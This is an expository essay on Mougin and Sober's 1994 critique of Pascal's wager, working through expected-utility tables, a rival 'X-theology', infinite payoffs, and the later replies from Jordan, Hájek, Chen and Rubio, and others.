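# Mougin and Sober's "Betting Against Pascal's Wager" and reasoning with infinite stakes

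## Pascal's wager as a decision problem, up to 1994

Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God from the *Pensées*, the unfinished notes of the French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662). Pascal argued that belief is the better bet for anyone who is unsure, because the believer could win an endless happy life and risks very little. He was not trying to prove that God exists. In *Betting against Pascal's Wager*, Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober (1994) argued that this reasoning fails even for someone who thinks Pascal is probably right about heaven and hell. They introduce a rival theology in which atheists fare very well after death and theists very badly, and ask whether Pascal's advice is robust, meaning that it stays the same when more realistic assumptions replace its simplifying ones. Most critics of the wager object to Pascal's assumptions about the afterlife. Mougin and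 Sober grant him those assumptions, which makes their challenge harder to dismiss. Philosophers still cite the paper. Amos Wollen (2022), in *Pascal's Wager*, takes from it the godless universe that sends atheists to heaven, and Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson (2025), in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, cite it on versions of the wager with a finite prize.

### The bet

The wager runs on expected utility: the value of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability and then added up. Hájek and Jackson explain it with a coin. If it lands heads you receive $10, and if it lands tails you pay $1. Taking the bet is worth (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and refusing is worth 0, so the theory tells you to take it. (No single toss pays $4.50. That is about what the bet would earn per toss if you took it again and again.)

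Now suppose the coin is weighted, so that heads has some other probability p. The bet is then worth 10p − (1 − p), which is more than 0 only if p is above 1/11. Below that you should refuse, although the prizes are the same.

Mougin and Sober treat belief in God the same way. The probability that God exists is p, and four letters stand for how well things go for the person choosing:

| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) |
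|---|---|---|
| Theism | a | b |
| Atheism | c | d |

Theism has an expected utility of pa + (1 − p)b, and atheism of pc + (1 − p)d. Collect the terms for each column and you get their inequality (1). Theism is the better bet if and only if

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b)

If God exists, the theist is better off than the atheist by a − c. If God doesn't exist, the atheist is better off than the theist by d − b, the value of free Sundays, the "poisonous pleasures" of glory and luxury, and anything else a religious person gives up.

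In the *Pensées*, Pascal begins with finite prizes, imagining a bet of one life, at even odds, to win two lives or three. This example fits the table. Suppose the believer gives up one life's worth of worldly enjoyment and gets three lives if God exists and nothing otherwise, while the unbeliever keeps the one life either way. Then a = 3, b = 0, and c and d are both 1. Inequality (1) becomes 2p > 1 − p, which holds when p is above 1/3. At even odds, theism has an expected value of 1.5 lives and atheism 1, so theism is the better choice. If someone puts the probability of God at 1/5, the expected value of theism falls to 0.6 lives, and atheism is better.

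With a prize of two lives the threshold is 1/2, which is why Pascal says that at even odds you "might" wager for two lives but would "have to play" for three. In general, a prize of n lives gives a threshold of 1/n, so anyone whose p is above one in a thousand should wager for a thousand lives. But however large n gets, a sceptic whose p is below 1/n can still decline.

### What an infinite prize does

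To close that gap Pascal makes the prize "an infinity of an infinitely happy life" and points out that "what you stake is finite". So a is now ∞, while b, c and d are ordinary numbers. The left side of (1) is infinite, the right side is finite, and the inequality holds whether p is one half or one in a trillion. There is no threshold any more. Only a person who gives God a probability of exactly zero escapes, since by the usual convention 0 × ∞ = 0. (Some readers of Pascal make hell infinitely bad. That changes nothing here, because it only lowers c.)

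All of this depends on infinite utility, written ∞, staying infinite when multiplied by any positive probability. Suppose a millionth of ∞ were some finite number N. Then ∞ would equal 1,000,000 × N, which is finite, and that is a contradiction. The same argument works for any positive probability p, because if p × ∞ were N, then ∞ would equal N divided by p, which is also finite. Similarly, if we removed all but every millionth day from an endless row of happy days, the remaining row would still be endless.

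Pascal writes that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", and subtracting a finite amount doesn't reduce it either. The burdens of a religious life therefore don't affect the calculation, however miserable that life is.

The same arithmetic creates two problems for Pascal's argument. If half of ∞ is ∞, then letting a coin decide whether you become a believer (a mixed strategy) has the same expected utility as becoming one. And ∞ − ∞ has no definite value, so inequality (1) can't be evaluated if the atheist also has a chance of an infinite reward.

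The argument may not need an infinite prize. Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's possible audience is finite, so someone in it has the lowest positive p, and a large enough finite prize would push the threshold below that. Such a wager would apply to everyone the original was meant to persuade. But it also brings back the threshold, so people would again have to argue about how probable God's existence is and how good heaven would be.

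### Which wager, and what it asks for

Mougin and Sober discuss the standard modern wager and leave aside what Pascal himself intended. This omission is reasonable, because Pascal's text is disordered. Ian Hacking, a philosopher who wrote on the history of probability, described it in 1972 as two sheets of paper with handwriting going in all directions, and found several arguments in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* lists three.

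In one of the three arguments, the theist does better in both columns of the table, in this life as well as the next, so belief is the better bet whatever p is. Another sets p at 1/2, which Hacking thought "a monstrous premiss". The third has the infinite prize and works for any positive p. Philosophers now usually mean this third argument by "Pascal's wager", and it is Mougin and Sober's target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* lists them among the critics who concede that it is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from the table, a positive p and the rule of maximizing expected utility.

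The wager offers only prudential reasons to believe that God exists. A prudential reason is a reason to think that believing a proposition would be good for the believer, whereas an evidential reason is a reason to think that the proposition is true. Jackson gives an example in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*. Believing that you are smarter than average would be good for your self-esteem, but that benefit is not evidence that you are.

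In the wager, assigning a probability p to God's existence is different from coming to believe in God, though the two are easy to confuse. The probability is an input, and it is supposed to reflect whatever evidence you have. Belief is one of the two options, a state you could get yourself into, with consequences like any other. Someone whose p is one in a hundred can accept every step of the argument, conclude that she had better become a believer, and still think there is almost certainly no God. The argument gives her a reason to want to become someone whose p is higher, without giving her any evidence for raising it.

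### Three old objections

Two of the three traditional objections to the wager concern how odd it is to want this. Mougin and Sober reject both and accept the third.

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. His famous example is a shipowner who talks himself into trusting an old and doubtful ship, sends it out full of emigrants, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford judges the man guilty and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had returned safely. If Clifford is right, it is wrong to believe in God for the sake of a reward, however large.

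Clifford argues that even a private and harmless belief is wrong if held carelessly, because believing carelessly makes people credulous, and a society that loses the habit of testing things "must sink back into savagery". Mougin and Sober reply that this is itself a prudential argument, since it appeals to the bad effects of a way of believing. If effects are what count, the effects Pascal describes must be counted too, and an eternity of happiness outweighs a good deal of harm from credulity.

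I think the reply mostly works, though "prudential" is a loose word for a harm that falls on society more than on the believer. But in Clifford's example of the ship that comes home, no harm is done, and he says that right and wrong depend on how the man got his belief. Someone who takes that as the basic principle can keep the ban on believing without sufficient evidence, but will need a foundation for it other than harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantians and virtue ethicists are likely to be more willing than utilitarians to look for one. Clifford is less strict about action. He allows that we must often act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, so going to mass on a slim chance might be acceptable. He condemns pushing doubts away and avoiding the books and people that would raise them.

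The next objection is that nobody can believe at will. A man offered $1,000 to believe that the sky is green could not do it, however much he needed the money. Pascal anticipated this objection. His imaginary opponent says he is made in such a way that he cannot believe, and Pascal tells him to act as if he did, taking holy water and having masses said, until he comes to believe. This method is slow and unreliable, but we can do few things just by deciding to do them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of getting to school, which also requires getting up, getting dressed and starting to walk.

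Mougin and Sober have a quicker answer, which doesn't depend on whether taking holy water leads to belief. The wager can be a tool for assessing beliefs even if it never persuades anyone. An insomniac cannot fall asleep by resolving to, but she would still be better off asleep. Likewise, theism could be the better state for someone who has no way of reaching it.

The remaining issue is the theology, which Mougin and Sober define as a set of conditional claims about what happens to believers and unbelievers if God exists and if he does not. Pascal's theology, which they call P-theology, is that if God exists, theists go to heaven and atheists to hell, and if he doesn't, death is the end. The payoffs in the table depend on this theology. Yet Pascal also says that "reason can decide nothing here", and it is hard to see how someone who can't tell whether there is a God could know whom God rewards.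 Mougin and Sober think this is a strong objection, because Pascal assumes a particular theology without justifying it.

The many-gods objection is that Pascal's table leaves out other possible gods with rewards of their own. It descends from a remark by Denis Diderot, first published in 1770, that an imam could say just as much as Pascal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into a table with two gods, each of whom rewards his own worshippers infinitely and punishes the other's infinitely. If both gods have positive probability, worshipping either one brings a chance of ∞ and a chance of −∞, so its expected value is undefined. Without the punishments, the two religions tie at ∞. Either way, the wager gives no reason to join one religion rather than the other.

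Later critics extended the list. J. L. Mackie added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and of Odin. James Cargile showed that there can be as many gods as real numbers, by imagining for each real number x a god who likes contemplating x above all else. Michael Martin and Mackie discussed a god who rewards people for staying sceptical when evidence is missing and punishes those who took up religion out of self-interest. This god is a problem for the fallback position that the wager at least supports believing in some god or other, because he punishes people who believe for Pascal's reasons.

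A Pascalian can try to answer these objections by supplying the justification that Pascal left out, as William Lycan and George Schlesinger did in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than his rivals and so deserves a higher probability, just as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Many people will find this argument unconvincing. But if the only problem with Pascal's theology is that he gave no grounds for it, good grounds would solve the problem. Mougin and Sober wanted objections that would hold even then, so they start by granting that P-theology is probable.

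## Mougin and Sober's two objections of 1994

Because P-theology is conditional, someone can think it very likely to be true while thinking it very unlikely that God exists. A lapsed Catholic, for example, might be nearly sure that there is no God, but also nearly sure that if there is one, he is the God she heard about at school, who sends believers to heaven and unbelievers to hell. Pascal's argument ought to work on her if it works on anyone.

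Pascal's table treats P-theology as certain, because it has no column in which P-theology is false. Mougin and Sober treat it as only very probable and give the remaining probability to a rival, X-theology. According to X-theology, atheists do very well after death and theists do very badly, whether or not God exists.

The words "whether or not God exists" set X-theology apart from the many-gods objection. A Pascalian can answer that objection by arguing about what a god would be like, for example that a perfect being wouldn't reward people for denying him. But X-theology could be true in a universe with no god at all, where unbelievers simply happen to go on to something wonderful. Arguments about the divine character don't touch that version. (It is a strange idea, but the objection doesn't need it to be likely.)

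### Adding a column for X-theology

Write G for "God exists", h for the value of heaven and −k for the value of hell, and count death as the end as 0. If either P-theology or X-theology is true, there are three cases:

| | God exists, P-theology true | No God, P-theology true | X-theology true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theism | h | 0 | −k |
| Atheism | −k | 0 | h |

Theism has an expected utility of Pr(G and P) × h − Pr(X) × k. For atheism it is Pr(X) × h − Pr(G and P) × k. Subtract the second from the first and you get

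(h + k) × (Pr(G and P) − Pr(X))

Heaven is better than hell, so h + k is positive, and the sign of the whole depends only on the second bracket. This gives Mougin and Sober's condition (3). Theism is the better bet if and only if

Pr(G and P) > Pr(X)

Neither h nor k appears in it. The middle column has dropped out too, since everyone gets the same there.

For example, the lapsed Catholic might assign a probability of 0.98 to P-theology, 0.02 to X-theology and 0.01 to God's existence, and treat God's existence as independent of which theology is true. The probability that God exists and P-theology is true is then 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098. In this example, heaven is worth 1,000,000 and hell −1,000,000.

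| | God and P (0.0098) | No God and P (0.9702) | X (0.02) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theism | 1,000,000 | 0 | −1,000,000 | −10,200 |
| Atheism | −1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 10,200 |

She should stay an atheist, although she thinks Pascal is 98% likely to be right about heaven and hell. Almost all of that 98% comes from the middle column, where there is no God and death is the end for everybody. Pascal's heaven and hell are real only in the first column, which she thinks is about half as probable as X-theology.

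Raising the value of heaven and lowering that of hell doesn't help theism. If heaven is worth a billion and hell minus a billion, theism totals −10,200,000 and atheism 10,200,000. Atheism still wins if heaven and hell differ in magnitude. With heaven at 1,000,000 and hell at only −1,000, theism scores 9,780 and atheism 19,990.

In the finite wager with Pascal's original table, a Pascalian could answer any sceptic by raising the prize. Here, with P-theology at 0.98 and X-theology at 0.02, theism is the better bet only if the probability of God is above 0.02/0.98, or 1/49, however large the prize is.

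The fixed threshold depends on X-theology's rewards and punishments being as large as Pascal's. If they were a tenth of the size, the gap between theist and atheist would be 2,000,000 where God exists and P-theology is true, but only 200,000 where X-theology is true. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 19,600 in favour of theism against 4,000 in favour of atheism. A Pascalian who could show that any rival afterlife must have much smaller rewards and punishments would therefore have an answer, but it is hard to see what the argument for that would be.

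Assuming that P and X are the only two theologies is less restrictive than it looks. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, a chapter on the arithmetic of the argument, lists several kinds of conceivable god, including Very Nice Gods, who reward everyone however they wager. With finite payoffs, such a god adds the same amount to both rows, so the contribution cancels out. The burdens of a religious life don't cancel, but if the payoffs of heaven and hell are large, they matter only when the two probabilities in condition (3) are almost equal.

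None of this makes atheism the better bet in general. Someone who thinks God's existence is as likely as not, and otherwise agrees with the lapsed Catholic, has 0.49 on one side of condition (3) and 0.02 on the other, so theism is easily the better bet for them. Most people would also give X-theology a probability far below 0.02. If that probability is one in a million, theism is the better bet for anyone who gives God's existence a probability above about one in a million, which includes nearly every agnostic and many atheists.

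Pascal can no longer claim that the size of p doesn't matter. He wanted an argument for people who think reason can't tell them whether God exists, but condition (3) requires them to compare the probability of God with the probability of a rival account of the afterlife. If reason can decide nothing here, they can't make that comparison.

### When the payoffs are infinite

In Pascal's own wager the prize is infinite, and Mougin and Sober say that theism and atheism then tie. Their verdict needs qualifying, because whether the two tie depends on how bad hell is.

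If heaven is infinitely good and hell is only finitely bad, the theist has a 0.0098 chance of ∞ and a 0.02 chance of losing a million, for an expected value of ∞. The atheist has a 0.02 chance of ∞ and a 0.0098 chance of losing a million, which also gives ∞, so the two tie, as Mougin and Sober say. They also tie, at −∞, if hell is infinitely bad and heaven is only finitely good.

If heaven is worth ∞ and hell −∞, the theist's expected utility is 0.0098 × ∞ + 0.02 × (−∞), or ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The atheist's is also ∞ − ∞, with the probabilities swapped. Since ∞ + 5 = ∞, subtracting ∞ from both sides would make ∞ − ∞ equal to 5, and the same steps would work for any other finite number. Because neither act has a defined expected utility, the two can't be tied, and neither can rank above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone in this situation as unable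 to evaluate her possible actions at all.

Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, show how serious this problem is with two biased coins. Each yields a utility of ∞ on heads and −∞ on tails. The first lands heads nine times in ten, the second one time in ten. Anybody would choose the first, but expected utility theory in its simple infinite form can't rank them.

Hájek and Jackson find an infinitely bad hell hard to square with Pascal's text, because he writes that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. If they are right, heaven is infinitely good but hell is only finitely bad, and the tie is the correct result for Pascal's own theology. His conclusion fails in either case, because neither a tie nor two undefined totals gives a reason to prefer belief.

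The coins suggest letting the probabilities count even when the prizes are infinite. Hájek and Jackson report a similar view, that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is clearly better than a 0.1 chance of it. But this change doesn't answer the objection from X-theology. The theist's chance of heaven is Pr(G and P) and the atheist's is Pr(X), so choosing the better chance brings back condition (3), under which the lapsed Catholic should again stay as she is. Chen and Rubio reach much the same conclusion more carefully, by replacing ∞ with surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is less than the whole and subtraction always has an answer. They find that the right religion to bet on depends on how probable each one is, and they call their analysis very similar to Mougin and Sober's finite one.

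### Changing the theology instead

Mougin and Sober's second objection is that if prudence can change someone's belief about God, it can also change her belief about P-theology.

The lapsed Catholic believes that there is no God and that P-theology is true. She has some reason to be anxious, since by her own theology she will go to hell if she is wrong about God. Pascal's cure is to become a theist. But she could instead remain an atheist and adopt X-theology, and then she would face her death with some confidence.

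Under both P-theology and X-theology, a person's fate depends on whether she believes in God, not on which theology she accepts. An atheist who switches theologies but remains an atheist therefore changes only her peace of mind.

| | P-theology true | X-theology true |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist who believes P-theology | hell if God exists, otherwise nothing; anxious in this life | heaven; anxious in this life |
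| Atheist who believes X-theology | hell if God exists, otherwise nothing; calm in this life | heaven; calm in this life |

The second row is better in both columns, so she should believe X-theology whatever the probabilities are. Mougin and Sober say in their abstract that Pascal "never considered" this wager. He could hardly object that she has no evidence for X-theology, because his own argument recommends adopting a belief for its benefits. If she can't believe X-theology at will, the same difficulty applies to belief in God.

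This table leaves out the option of becoming a theist. Put it back and there are four combinations of belief to choose from, and four ways the world might be:

| What she believes | God, P true | No God, P true | God, X true | No God, X true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God exists, P-theology | heaven | nothing | hell | hell |
| God exists, X-theology | heaven, after a life of dread | nothing, after a life of dread | hell, after a life of dread | hell, after a life of dread |
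| No God, P-theology | hell, after an anxious life | nothing, after an anxious life | heaven, after an anxious life | heaven, after an anxious life |
| No God, X-theology | hell | nothing | heaven | heaven |

She starts in the third row. The fourth row is better in every column, so she shouldn't stay in the third. She shouldn't move to the second row either, since a theist who accepts X-theology expects to be damned, and the first row is better than the second in every column. She can therefore move to the first row and believe in God and P-theology, as Pascal wants, or move to the fourth, where she still denies God but believes X-theology.

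This adds less to the first objection than it seems to. The table shows that she should leave the third row, but to choose between the two end points she has to compare heaven and hell, and the anxiety is tiny by comparison. Suppose the anxiety lowers the value of her position by 100, and she now gives X-theology a probability of only 0.001 and P-theology 0.999, with God still at 0.01. Her present position is worth −9,090. Believing X-theology would raise that to −8,990, a gain of 100. Believing in God and P-theology would raise it to 8,990, a gain of 18,080, so she would be foolish to choose the end point that only cures her anxiety.

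With her original numbers, the comparison is reversed and X-theology is the right end point. But condition (3) already implied that she should remain an atheist, so the only new advice is to be a calm one. In both cases, nearly all of the conclusion follows from the first objection.

The second objection has independent force only when Pr(G and P) and Pr(X) are equal. Then the afterlife gives no reason to prefer either end point, and both cure the anxiety equally well. For example, both probabilities are zero for someone who is certain that death is the end. It would be odd for her to be anxious about hell, though fears learned in childhood can outlast the beliefs behind them. If she is anxious, Pascal's theology and X-theology would comfort her equally, and any burdens of religious practice in this life would count in favour of X-theology. This is a narrow case, and the paper's main result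 doesn't depend on it.

### Umbrellas and Professor Smith

If small doubts about P-theology can overturn Pascal's advice, perhaps small doubts can overturn any advice. Mougin and Sober answer that many practical decisions are robust, meaning they would stay the same if we put the complications back in.

In *Pascal's wager revisited*, Jordan (1998) calls the first objection the fragility problem and illustrates robustness with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. One background assumption is that you will get wet if you are out in the rain without one. That isn't quite certain, but treating it as certain does no harm.

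To see why, suppose the chance of rain is 40%, a soaking loses you 10 units of utility, and carrying an umbrella loses you 1. If rain is sure to soak you without the umbrella, leaving it at home has an expected loss of 4, compared with 1 for carrying it, so you take it. Now add a complication like the wager's, a 2% chance that the world works backwards, so that people with umbrellas get soaked whatever the weather and people without them stay dry. The expected loss is now 1.2 if you carry the umbrella and 3.92 if you leave it. You still take it, because the 2% chance of a backwards world is too small to outweigh the 40% chance of rain.

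By this test the wager is robust for some people. Someone who thinks God is as likely to exist as not can give X-theology a probability of 2% and still take Pascal's advice. The wager fails for the people Pascal most needed to persuade, those who think God's existence very improbable. He has to argue that they should act on a very small probability because the stakes are so large, but the same reasoning can support a different choice based on any other small probability with equally large stakes.

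Carrying an umbrella is an action, not a belief, so the problem might still lie with prudential reasons for belief. Mougin and Sober test this with the example of Professor Smith, whose student Fred threatens her to make her believe something. Her reason to believe it is as purely prudential as Pascal's.

At first she might assume that Fred will certainly harm her if she doesn't believe it and certainly leave her alone if she does. More realistically, he might be bluffing, and he might harm her anyway. Let s be the probability that he harms her if she doesn't believe it, r the probability that he harms her if she does, H how bad the harm would be, and c what it costs her to hold a belief she has no evidence for. She is better off believing if

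(s − r) × H > c

If s is 0.5, r is 0.05, H is 1,000 and c is 20, the left side is 450, far more than 20. If Fred bluffs more than she thought and s is only 0.25, the left side is still 200, so she can doubt Fred a good deal and still have her reason.

When c is small, this condition comes down to s being greater than r, which looks much like condition (3). X-theology has a counterpart here too, since Fred might despise people who give in and harm only them. Then r would be greater than s, and Professor Smith ought to resist. So the difference between her case and Pascal's can't lie in the form of the argument.

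Professor Smith differs from Pascal's reader in what she knows. Mougin and Sober point out in a note that her case rests on well-confirmed knowledge of how people behave. People who make threats generally want something, and they are more likely to carry out the threat if they don't get it. She has seen this many times, as everybody has, so she can say with some confidence that s is greater than r, even if she has never met anyone quite like Fred. Without this knowledge she would be guessing, just as Pascal's reader is guessing about which believers and unbelievers do well after death.

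So a prudential reason for believing a proposition requires evidence about what will happen to people who believe it, though not evidence that it is true. In Fred's case, it is easy to have the first kind of evidence without the second. In religion, people tend to lack both, because someone who can't tell whether there is a God usually can't tell what happens to theists and atheists after death.

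This is awkward for William James, who wrote in *The Will to Believe* (excerpted by PBS's *The Question of God*) that our passional nature "not only lawfully may, but must, decide an option" of certain kinds when the intellect can't settle it. On Mougin and Sober's analysis, we often don't know which belief would do us good in those cases either.

Mougin and Sober defend objectivity, the policy of believing only on the evidence, for cases like Pascal's, where the argument for departing from the evidence relies on insufficiently supported claims about the consequences of belief. Unlike Clifford, they allow exceptions to the policy, because Professor Smith is one.

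## Replies from 1998 on and the debate over infinite utility

Four years after Mougin and Sober's paper, Jordan defended Pascal against both of their objections. He answered the fragility problem in two ways that kept the infinite prize, but then advised Pascalians to give it up.

### Ties and zero probabilities

Jordan first answers that no decision is fragile if there are infinite utilities. Suppose there is a remote chance that opening an umbrella leads to something infinitely bad, and a remote chance that being caught in the rain without one does too. Carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home then both have an expected utility of −∞. Changing the forecast from 40% to 90%, or making the remote chances a thousand times larger, leaves both at −∞. Only a change between zero and a positive probability makes a difference. Jordan concludes that anyone who allows infinite utilities loses the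 distinction between robust and fragile decisions, and so can't use it against the wager.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't help Pascal. These decisions are robust only because the options tie, and a tie gives nobody a reason to become a theist. Mougin and Sober made the one change that still matters. Pascal's table in effect gives X-theology a probability of zero, and raising that to any positive number, while keeping hell finitely bad, changes the verdict from "believe" to a tie.

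Jordan's second answer is to set the probability back to zero. He rejects the principle that every logically possible proposition must have a probability above zero. It is logically possible that Jones never had parents, but Jones would be unreasonable to give that any probability. Jordan thinks a "cooked-up theology" with no credible evidence behind it can also be given a probability of zero. Its infinite reward then adds nothing to the atheist's expected utility, which is again lower than the theist's.

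This exposes Jones to a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair by her own probabilities but are sure to lose her money. Jordan accepts this because only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it. The problem is a little less serious than he says. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, describes it as a semi-Dutch book, in which Jones can't come out ahead and might lose. For example, she would count as fair a bet that pays her nothing if she had parents and takes her house if she didn't.

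The afterlife is a harder case. Under the usual rules for revising probabilities, a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. So someone who gives X-theology a probability of zero is as sure about what follows death as Jones is about her parents. But Pascal was writing for people who think reason can't even tell them whether there is a God.

An atheist can also use Jordan's answer. If a lack of credible evidence justifies giving X-theology a probability of zero, then an atheist who sees no credible evidence for God can give God's existence a probability of zero too, and the wager no longer applies to her. Jordan calls such a person a "nonsensical atheist", but the obvious reason for saying so is the principle that every possibility gets some probability, which he gave up when he assigned zero to X-theology. As Hájek points out, Pascal could have used this principle to argue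 for his premise that everyone should give God's existence a positive probability.

### Jordan's finite wager

Jordan's preferred solution is to treat heaven as enormously but finitely good. Standard decision theory has an axiom that if you prefer one prize to another, you should prefer the gamble that gives you a better chance of the prize you prefer. With an infinite prize, a nine in ten chance and a one in ten chance have the same expected utility, so someone who maximizes expected utility has to violate the axiom. But the case for maximizing expected utility rests on axioms like this one. Pascal can't easily appeal to long-run averages instead, since the bet on God's existence is made only once.

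The finite wager has a smaller audience. Jordan expects it to persuade agnostics, who put the probability of God's existence at 1/2, and some of the "convinced atheists", who put it somewhere between zero and 1/2. He divides these atheists into thirds. The upper third might well be persuaded, along with some of the middle third, but the bottom third would "no doubt" not be. Hájek is "quite at a loss" to see where the thirds come from, because Jordan never says how good heaven is, and the wager would work for all of them if the finite reward were large enough.

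Once X-theology is in the decision table with stakes as large as Pascal's, neither of them has the boundary right. Under Mougin and Sober's condition (3), the boundary is where the probability that God exists and P-theology is true equals the probability of X-theology. With the lapsed Catholic's figures for the two theologies, the threshold for the probability that God exists was 1/49, so the wager works for most of Jordan's bottom third, which runs from zero to 1/6. If the two theologies have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold is 1/4, and the wager fails for all of the bottom third and part of the middle third. A bigger prize changes neither threshold if X-theology's prize grows with it.

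Jordan quotes condition (3) and notes that it requires equal stakes. According to a footnote, his own argument assumes either that theism has a vastly greater utility than its alternatives, that X-theology has a probability of zero, or that holding standard beliefs has a much greater expected utility than holding odd ones. To explain why X-theology's stakes would be so much smaller, he tentatively suggests that a being who rewarded and punished people contrary to our sense of fairness couldn't be trusted. That may count against a perverse god, but X-theology could also be true in a universe with no god, where there is nobody to trust. Appealing to fairness is also risky for a Pascalian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terence Penelhum argued in 1971 that a plan that deprives honest unbelievers of eternal happiness is itself immoral.

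Jordan disagrees with Mougin and Sober less than his tone implies. He defends the wager for people who think God's existence fairly likely, and condition (3) also recommends theism to them as long as they find X-theology less likely. Mougin and Sober were concerned with people who think God's existence very unlikely, and Jordan concedes that the finite wager does not work for many of them.

Jordan does think the wager also applies to agnostics who give God's existence no definite probability. They can't work out expected utilities, but he thinks they can use dominance, choosing an act that is at least as good as the alternative in every case and better in some. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a strong form of dominance with a magician's coin you know nothing about. A bet on heads pays $2 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. A bet on tails pays nothing if it lands heads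 and $1 if it lands tails. You can tell that you should bet on heads without knowing any probabilities.

Suppose the coin could also land on its edge, in which case a bet on heads pays nothing and a bet on tails pays $2. Neither bet dominates any more, so you need some idea of how likely each result is. X-theology does the same to Jordan's argument, because atheists do better than theists if it is true. His agnostic could restore dominance by being certain that X-theology is false, but that certainty would be strange in someone who won't assign a probability to God's existence. Even without X-theology, dominance may not be enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Hájek argued in 2012 that even stronger forms of dominance than Jordan's don't make wagering for God rationally required.

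### Is X-theology a live hypothesis?

Mougin and Sober's second objection was that an atheist anxious about hell can cure her anxiety by adopting X-theology instead of belief in God. Jordan calls this the migration problem. Graham Oppy had made a similar point, that such an argument shows someone that she must change some of her beliefs but "cannot tell me which beliefs need to be adjusted".

Jordan replies that no argument persuades everybody, and that the wager is for people to whom Pascal's God is a live hypothesis, one they could adopt without revising a great many of their other beliefs. Becoming a theist is a live option for many people, unlike becoming a Druid. If two beliefs have about the same prudential support, he says, it is more prudent to adopt the one that takes less revision, and for most people that won't be X-theology.

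Most people would find X-theology the harder of the two to believe, but it is less clear that the lapsed Catholic in the earlier example would have to revise more of her beliefs to accept it. She is about 99% sure that there is no God and 98% sure of P-theology. She must reverse the first opinion to follow Pascal and the second to adopt X-theology. Becoming a theist would also change how she thinks about prayer, miracles, suffering and churchgoing. Jordan admits that what people can readily believe is an empirical matter.

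His rule also applies only when the two beliefs have about equal support. If one offers a noticeably better chance of heaven, the trouble of revising one's beliefs is trivial by comparison. So the rule settles the case where the probability that God exists and P-theology is true equals the probability of X-theology, which is the only case where the second objection adds anything to the first. Jordan has a fair answer in that case, at least for people who find theism the easier change. But the rule doesn't answer the first objection, because X-theology can have a probability of 2% for someone who could never bring herself to believe it.

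### Tossing a coin for God

Hájek names Mougin and Sober among the critics who grant that the wager is valid, and argues that all of them conceded too much. His argument develops points that Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made in the 1980s.

Take Pascal's own table, with no rival theologies in it. Instead of becoming a believer, you toss a fair coin, and become one only if it lands heads. Half the time you get what wagering for God is worth, which is ∞, and half the time you get something finite. The expected utility of the toss is

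(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × a finite number) = ∞

which is just what the believer gets. The same goes for a die that has to land on six, or a lottery ticket that has to win. In fact you don't need a device at all. If you go and have a beer, there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway, and that chance multiplied by ∞ is ∞. Even a dedicated devil worshipper has some chance of ending up devout. Every act has the same infinite expected utility, so Pascal's premises give no reason to choose any one of them.

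Hájek uses the same arithmetic as Mougin and Sober. They used it to show that theism and atheism tie once a second theology is possible. Hájek gets a tie without a second theology by comparing a person's full chance of heaven with half that chance. Mougin and Sober already had what they needed to show that the argument they were granting was invalid.

Rejecting Pascal's premises doesn't quite get rid of the problem. If someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the premises are all true, they must still multiply any infinite utility by one in a million, and the result is infinite. Hájek has called this "Pascal's Revenge".

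Bradley Monton's *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* (2011) argues that if the coin lands tails, you have the same reason to toss it again, and that if you keep tossing you will almost certainly become a believer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Robertson answered in 2012 that you could instead roll dice with more and more sides (four, nine, sixteen and so on), which leaves only a 1/2 chance that you ever become a believer. Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied that an idealized person could roll uncountably many times and would then believe with probability 1. Hájek had already anticipated the question of what to do after tails. Your expected utility is still infinite whatever you do next, so nothing obliges you to toss again.

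He thinks the wager's logic can be repaired, and he offers four valid versions. The first uses a large finite prize, and the second measures the prize in surreal numbers. The third gives each outcome an earthly value and a heavenly one, and lets any gain in heavenly value outweigh any loss in earthly value. The fourth counts average happiness per unit of time over an endless life.

Hájek's objection to all four versions is a dilemma about the value of heaven. Pascal says "If you gain, you gain all", so nothing can be better than salvation, and adding to it must make no difference (∞ + 1 = ∞). But the wager also needs a half chance of salvation to be worth less than certain salvation, and half of plain ∞ is still ∞. The four versions avoid this problem, but each allows a prize greater than heaven. If heaven is worth the surreal number ω, for example, then ω + 1 is better and ω² is infinitely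 better.

The dilemma is serious for anyone trying to be faithful to Pascal, but someone simply deciding how to live has less reason to care whether a better heaven is conceivable. Chen and Rubio even doubt that it is rational to be indifferent between salvation and salvation plus an apple.

### What the repairs do to the 1994 objection

George Schlesinger proposed the simplest solution in 1994. When expected utilities are infinite, he argued, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability". This rules out tossing a coin to decide whether to wager, since the toss halves your chance of salvation. Jackson and Rogers (2019) similarly give cases in which it is clearly rational to prefer one infinite good to another, and conclude that the problem with mixed strategies is structural rather than substantive.

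Schlesinger's rule of choosing the option with the better chance of heaven answers the coin-flip objection to Pascal's wager. But it also brings back condition (3), so it still gives the lapsed Catholic no reason to give up atheism.

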